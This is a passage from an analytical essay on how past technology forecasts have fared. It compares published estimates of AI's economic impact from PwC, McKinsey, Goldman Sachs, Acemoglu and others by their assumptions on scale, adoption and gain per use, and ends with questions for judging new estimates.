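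Jim Carroll's scorecard in *You don't get to claim you can see the future* is looser. It sums up his review of 20 years of talks and blog posts on ten industries. He says he didn't cherry-pick, but he doesn't give the total number of predictions or a hit rate. One success he is proud of, "volatility is the new normal", written for manufacturers in 2006, has no date or measure that could prove it wrong. He also says most trends arrived faster than his audiences believed they would, but nobody recorded what the audiences believed.

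Carroll admits that he was sometimes too early. He says he read the science correctly but underestimated how strongly institutions, politics and habit resist change, an explanation that fits the record of adoption forecasts. He then presents the scorecard as proof of his method and directs readers to his current forecasts.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes his forecasts easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, covering the next 32 years. He promised to review them every January, as he recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2024 January 01* (Brooks, 2024). Because he fixed the list in advance, readers can check every prediction on it. The latest edition, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed. But he chose the questions and marks the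 answers himself, and as a founder of robot companies he has commercial interests.

Even when forecasters grade all their past predictions, they usually leave out the developments they failed to predict. A Gartner analyst told Pollock and Williams that the firm had failed to include the smartphone in its hype cycle, and new analysts now hear about the omission as a warning. Forecasters who grade themselves also rarely compare their accuracy with a baseline or check what happened to clients who followed their advice.

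### What clients may want instead

Clients may be paying for guidance more than accuracy. Gartner says they use hype cycles to learn about a technology's promise in their own industry. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) carries a notice that disclaims any warranty of accuracy and makes the reader responsible for the results. That is standard legal wording, but it fits a business that sells guidance. A hospital deciding whether to try a new system may learn more from an analyst who has spoken to 50 other hospitals than from an estimate that the technology has a 35% chance of success.

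This defence works well for private advice, which the client can question. It is weaker for published forecasts that give a date and a number, as is McKinsey's defence that its totals are not predictions. Forrester says its predictions are meant to help leaders make confident decisions, but without odds, leaders cannot tell how much confidence each prediction deserves.

### Telling bias from difficulty

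Forecasters with nothing to sell also get things wrong, as Greenpeace did on solar power and Frey and Osborne did on fast-food workers, so a wrong forecast from a consultancy is weak evidence of commercial bias.

Comparing forecasts on the same question from companies with different interests helps show how much those interests matter. Cisco, which sells network equipment, and Gartner, which does not, both forecast more than twice the actual number of connected devices for 2020, though Gartner counted a narrower group. Nearly all of the error was common to both, which suggests that Cisco's interest in selling equipment added little. But Gartner's clients include equipment makers, so the comparison is not fully independent.

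A better test would compare many forecasts of the same quantities, made in the same years, by organisations that gain from a high figure, a low one, or neither. Similar errors across the three groups would suggest that the problem is difficulty, while errors that follow each group's interests would suggest bias. Fye and colleagues found that the type of publication did not significantly affect accuracy. This is the closest existing evidence, but publication type is only a rough guide to who paid for a forecast.

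Researchers could also randomly assign forecasters to be paid for either accuracy or press mentions, then compare their forecasts. The most direct evidence would come from comparing the forecasts a firm publishes with the ones it uses for its own budgets and investments, but only the firms have those internal records. If the published figures were regularly higher, the ordinary difficulty of forecasting could not explain the gap.

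## What the record implies for today's AI-impact estimates

Published estimates of how much artificial intelligence will add to the economy range from less than 1% over ten years to 32% by 2030. Many forecasters multiplied some version of scale, adoption and gain per use, so readers can find the input on which two estimates differ and compare it with what people were doing in 2026.

### The main estimates

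PwC's *Sizing the prize* (2017) estimates that AI could raise world GDP in 2030 by up to 14%, or $15.7 trillion in 2016 prices. It counts robots and driverless vehicles as AI. PwC rated nearly 300 uses of AI, estimated how much automation would raise productivity in each region, and fed the results into a model of the world economy. Higher productivity accounts for $6.6 trillion of the total, and the other $9.1 trillion comes from consumers buying more because products are better or more personalized.

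PwC's model starts from a baseline in which technology keeps improving at its historical pace. PwC admits it is very hard to tell how much of AI's effect would add to that pace and how much would only help maintain it. It therefore describes its figure as the size of a prize, not an estimate of future growth. But elsewhere in the report, it writes that world GDP "will be up to 14% higher".

McKinsey's *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018) gives a similar figure for the same year, $13 trillion, or 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. It assumes that about 70% of companies will use at least one of five types of AI by 2030. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) covers only newer systems that generate text, images and code. It estimates that 63 uses of them could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, or $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion if workers also save time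 on other tasks. The 2023 figures are potential impacts with no target date, so no outcome could prove them wrong.

In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They examined the tasks in more than 900 US occupations and concluded that AI could do a quarter of current work. They expected this to raise annual growth in US output per hour by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years, starting when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. Their best-known estimate was a 7% rise in global GDP, or almost $7 trillion.

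Hatzius and colleagues wrote that the 1.5-point boost could "easily" be anything from 0.3 to 3.0 points, depending largely on how difficult a task AI can do. Their main case assumes AI can do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. The boost would be 0.3 points if AI stopped at level 2, and 2.9 points if it reached level 6, which includes tasks such as analysing the cost of medical care at all US hospitals. A shorter public version, Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, leaves out this range.

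The bank's economists left the 7% out of their main economic forecasts in 2023 because of the uncertainty. They later included a smaller effect. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that AI will add 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034, about a quarter of the earlier 1.5 points. The effect is smaller because their forecasts already included normal technological progress, so adding AI's full effect would count some of it twice, and because productivity growth tends to slow as countries develop. Goldman Sachs' *China's advances could boost AI impact on global GDP* puts the peak effect in the early 2030s.

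The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives the lowest well-known estimate. He expects AI to raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital that go into it, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied his formula with different inputs the same year and got 6.8%. Other academic estimates fall between these two or somewhat above 6.8%. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists several, including the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 1.5% by 2035.

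The most dramatic numbers of 2026 come from an institute belonging to Anthropic, which sells AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for the United States up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. In the substantial one, which matches what the median American in their survey expects, GDP rises by 8%. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy is then growing by 15% a year, compared with about 14% in China's best year since 1990.

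*Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%* (Ferreira, 2026) takes its headline from the extreme scenario, for which it gives a figure of $44.4 trillion. The top of McKinsey's range also made the headline in 2013. Korinek and Jones's team offer the scenarios as a way to compare possible futures, so if AI has little economic impact in 2030, that would not be evidence against the scenarios.

### Where the high and low figures part

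MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs of the three academic teams. The table adds those that can be extracted from the other estimates. In the first five rows, scale is the share of the economy in tasks that AI could affect, adoption is the share of those tasks where people would use it, and gain per use is the fall in cost.

| Estimate | Scale | Adoption | Gain per use | Time allowed | Result |
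|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 20% | 23% | 27% | 10 years | Productivity up 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 6 years | Productivity up 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 6 years | Productivity up 3.1% |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | 60% | 50% | 40% | 10 years | Productivity up 6.8% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 6 years | Productivity up 13.4% |
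| Hatzius and colleagues (2023) | 25% of US work | Half of businesses at the start | Usually 2–3 points of extra productivity growth a year at firms that adopt | 10 years after half adopt | US output per hour up 16% |
| PwC (2017) | Nearly 300 uses | Varies by region | Built into the model | 13 years | World GDP up 14% |
| McKinsey (2018) | Five types of AI | 70% of companies use at least one | Built into the model | 12 years | World GDP up $13 trillion |
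| McKinsey (2023) | 63 uses | No date | Estimated for each use | None | $2.6–4.4 trillion a year |

The formula behind the first five rows also multiplies by labour's share of the value produced, which ranges only from 53.5% to 60%. For Acemoglu, 20% × 23% × 27% × 53.5% gives 0.66%. Korinek's team express the fall in cost as a logarithm. The table converts this into an ordinary percentage, so multiplying across their rows gives too low a figure, by about a quarter in the extreme scenario.

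Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's. They assume AI can affect 3 times as much of the economy, with 2.2 times the adoption and 1.5 times the gain per use. In the extreme scenario, each of these three inputs is two to three times Acemoglu's. None is far-fetched on its own, but together they make the result 20 times as large. Because the scenario also covers a shorter period, its yearly growth is more than 30 times Acemoglu's.

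Some of Acemoglu's inputs were also narrow. His 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated what share of visual tasks would be worth automating at the prices of the time. His 27% is the average from two experiments, one on office writing and one on customer support.

American survey data offer a rough check on these inputs. Multiplying scale by adoption gives the share of the economy where people would use AI, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu after ten years, 12% for the substantial scenario in 2030, and 30% for Aghion and Bunel and for the extreme scenario. By the second quarter of 2026, Americans were already using generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours. Acemoglu's ten-year figure looks too low after two years, although an hour of chatbot use is not equivalent to an automated task.

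Acemoglu's estimate of the gain per use has held up better. Generative AI saved American workers 1.8% of their hours in 2025. Combined with the 6.3%, this suggests that work takes roughly a fifth less time with AI, a little below his 27%. If workers used all the saved time to produce more, total factor productivity would rise by about 1% (1.8% × 57%), already more than he expected by 2034. Either his productivity estimate is too low, or workers overstate their savings or keep some of the time for themselves.

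Goldman's higher estimate requires a much larger gain per user than generative AI now provides. Growth of 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years would make output per hour 16% higher, equivalent to saving 14% of working time. People who use generative AI at work save 5.4% of their time. Even if every worker in the country used it, the saving per user would have to rise to two and a half times its present level to reach 14%.

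### A correction from McKinsey's own audits

When McKinsey checked its older estimates for big data and the Internet of Things after five years, it found that people had captured between 10% and 60% of the potential it had estimated. The obvious next step is to apply those shares to its 2023 estimate for generative AI of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year.

| Audited case | Share captured after about five years | Corrected value for generative AI, $ trillion a year |
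|---|---|---|
| Big data in US health care and Europe's public sector | 10–20% | 0.3–0.9 |
| Big data in manufacturing | 20–30% | 0.5–1.3 |
| Internet of Things | About 50% | 1.3–2.2 |
| Big data in US retail | 30–40% | 0.8–1.8 |
| Location services | 50–60% | 1.3–2.6 |

For 2028, five years after McKinsey's 2023 estimate, the correction suggests a value of $0.3 trillion to $2.6 trillion, or 0.2% to 2.2% of the world's 2025 output. The correction also widens McKinsey's range, so that the top is ten times the bottom instead of 1.7 times.

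One outside figure for comparison is the value of the time that generative AI saved knowledge workers in 2025, very roughly $0.4 trillion to $0.5 trillion. After two and a half years, that is 9% to 19% of the potential McKinsey estimated in 2023. This is in line with the slowest of McKinsey's cases, though half of the five years remains.

The result is only a rough guide because it rests on two audits by one firm, which chose which of its own estimates to check and graded them itself. If the firm overestimated the potential to begin with, some of the shortfall will never be made up.

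The result also depends heavily on which row generative AI belongs in. A chatbot reaches people through phones and computers they already own, as maps and taxi apps did, which supports using the bottom row. A hospital that wants to use AI for records and billing still has the old software and payment rules that held back big data, which supports using the top row. The correction can only lower an estimate, but the true potential could be larger than $4.4 trillion. McKinsey valued 63 uses that looked plausible with the models of early 2023, and later models may be able to do work that nobody listed then.

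### How forecasts of AI's abilities have fared

Early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Forecasts of driverless cars in the 2010s were also too optimistic. Recently, AI has improved at language and mathematics faster than forecast.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. At the time, the best AI system solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%.

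The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, a tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions) and 80 specialists. In 2025 the institute checked the questions that had come due, four of which were about AI. Three concerned AI scores on sets of test questions, and the fourth concerned an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

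The Olympiad was the clearest miss. The superforecasters' median date for an AI gold medal was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. On that question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the specialists' 0.84.

Since then AI has moved from school competitions to research. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), mentions the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released it in November 2026.

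Four questions are a small sample, and all four had checkable answers. Mathematics also suits AI because a computer can check a proof, but much office work has no such check. Still, recent forecasts have tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do, so a belief that forecasters always exaggerate it is a poor reason to dismiss a new estimate. Goldman's analysts were probably too cautious as well. By 2026, AI models could do much of the analysis that the analysts had rated level 6 and assigned to a "much more powerful" AI. If ability were all that mattered, the 2.9 points would now be the better guide.

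Economists do not expect AI's abilities to translate into growth that directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). Yet the working paper reports that the median forecast for US growth in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

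The survey also asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the forecast for 2050 as growth of 3.5% a year. An economy doubles in 20 years at that rate, and in five at the 15% of Anthropic's extreme scenario. Both numbers assume very capable AI by 2030, so most of the gap between them must come from different views of how much such AI would raise GDP. The respondents answered before the mathematical results of late 2026, which might have changed their view of AI progress but not necessarily of its effect on GDP.

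### Adoption, revenue and output in 2026

Generative AI has spread faster than most of the technologies in older forecasts. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of American workers were using it or a similar system for their jobs. OpenAI's revenue rose from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13 billion in 2025. Carollo and colleagues find that companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable part of the US software industry's output, but that most firms don't use AI very intensively, if they use it at all.

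The effect on productivity is harder to find. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. That growth was still above the 1.5% that Goldman's economists took as the normal pace in 2023, but Carollo and his co-authors think the improvement mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. They judge AI's effect on overall productivity to be small so far.

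GDP is currently a poor measure of AI's benefits because it also counts spending on building AI. When a company spends $10 billion on a new data centre, the part spent domestically adds to GDP immediately, whether or not the machines ever do useful work. Spending on data centres has also raised the prices of memory chips and other parts enough to increase overall inflation.

The 2.1% figure does not show which estimate is right. Goldman's economists expected nothing measurable before 2027, and in Anthropic's extreme scenario most of the growth comes late. PwC's estimate is more open to doubt, because PwC expected North America to get its fastest boost in the years just after 2017 and a somewhat smaller one from the mid-2020s. So far there is little evidence of that early boost.

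How soon the statistics could decide depends on the size of the claim. Suppose productivity growth typically strays from its average by 1.2 percentage points in a single year, and the years are independent. The average over n years then strays by 1.2/√n. If a boost has to be twice that to stand out, it takes

years needed = (2.4 ÷ boost)²

The extreme scenario's gain of 2.1 points a year would show up clearly in national statistics within two years of starting, and Goldman's 1.5 points within three. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 would take about 12 years, and Acemoglu's 0.07 more than a thousand. Researchers can therefore use national statistics to refute the highest estimates fairly quickly, but never to confirm the lowest one. To confirm it, they would have to add up savings measured inside companies.

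### Will organisations slow the gains again?

The history of the electric motor and the personal computer supports expecting another long delay. Hatzius and colleagues found that productivity took off about 20 years after each invention, once roughly half of American businesses had adopted it. A similar delay counted from ChatGPT's release would last until 2042. They also calculated that if companies took 20 years instead of ten to realise the gains, the yearly boost would be about half as large.

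Factory sensors also stalled between promising pilots and wide use. Survey data on AI already show a somewhat similar pattern, since the time saved per user stayed at about 5% while the models improved greatly. This suggests that better models alone are not enough to increase the time saved.

Those who expect AI to affect the economy faster than past technologies did can argue that, unlike sensors or electric motors, AI could help with its own introduction. Much of the delay comes from office work, such as rewriting old programs, cleaning up records, redesigning procedures and training staff, and an AI that can do office work can do part of that. AI that does research could also speed up the development of the next generation of AI.

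The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved towards this view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

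Not everyone who follows the field closely agrees. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The two dates are for different events, since an AI could match the best experts in 2030 and still leave a lot of work to people for another ten years.

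EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes a related idea from the economist Alex Imas and co-authors. They suggest that the timing of the impact may depend on when AI can do individual tasks competently and when it can coordinate work within a firm. The flat 5% saving would make sense if AI had passed the first threshold in many occupations but not the second. For example, a lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time still has to wait for the client, the other side and the partner who signs it off.

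Waiting for physical experiments limits how much AI can raise research output. If experiments take half the time in a research project and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long as before, so the laboratory produces 1.8 times as much. With infinitely fast AI, it produces at most twice as much. Imas and his co-authors' scenarios range from a doubling of scientific output in some fields to 15 times as much in computer science and statistics if AI takes over the non-physical work. By the same arithmetic, a 15-fold gain requires the work left for people to be only about 7% of the original total.

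This makes a fast effect much more plausible in software than in medicine or construction. It also gives new companies an advantage, as in location services, because they can organise around AI from the start and take customers from firms that cannot. But new hospitals, banks and power companies need licences, buildings and customers' trust, which AI cannot produce by working faster.

The extreme scenario requires all this to happen very quickly. If AI's share of work rises along an S-curve from 6.3% of hours in mid-2026 to almost half in 2030, the early growth rate k has to be about 0.65, compared with about 0.37 for plug-in cars. Software spreads more easily than cars, which people keep for years, so 0.65 is not impossible. But the 6.3% counts hours in which a person uses AI, while the scenario is about work that AI does itself. That share starts lower, so k would have to be even higher.

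The past record gives some support to both high and low estimates of AI's economic impact. Forecasters have underestimated how soon AI could do tasks on a screen, but overestimated how quickly organisations would change in response to new technology. For a forecast of 15% growth in 2030 to be right, organisations would have to start changing as quickly as forecasters expect within four years. The first sign would probably be a rise in the time saved per user, well before any effect shows in GDP.

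### What to ask of a new estimate

Most of the trouble with the estimates above would come to light if a reader put a few questions to them.

- Is it a forecast or a potential, and for which year? McKinsey's $4.4 trillion has no date, and scenarios without probabilities are no easier to score.
- What is the comparison? An estimate can measure AI against frozen technology, against normal progress, or against today. Goldman's economists cut their figure partly because normal progress was already in their forecasts.
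- Does the number describe a level or a rate? "7%" is a one-off rise in GDP spread over years, while "1.5 points" comes back every year for ten years. PwC's 14% by 2030 amounts to about one point a year.
- Can scale, adoption and gain per use be separated, and where did each come from?
- Who counts as a user? Goldman's ten years start when half of businesses have adopted AI. At the end of 2025 only 18% of American firms had, but those firms employed 78% of the labour force, so the ten years have begun by one measure and not by the other.
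- Did anyone measure the gain, or did users estimate it? In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of that spring, and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal, but people's ability to judge their own speed may not have.
- How capable does AI have to be for the number to hold? An estimate from 2023 may assume too little here and still be too high overall.
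- What would a plain trend give, and what result next year would make the forecaster lower the figure? If no result would, the estimate is of little use for deciding when to invest.
- How did the same people's earlier estimates turn out, and did somebody else do the marking?
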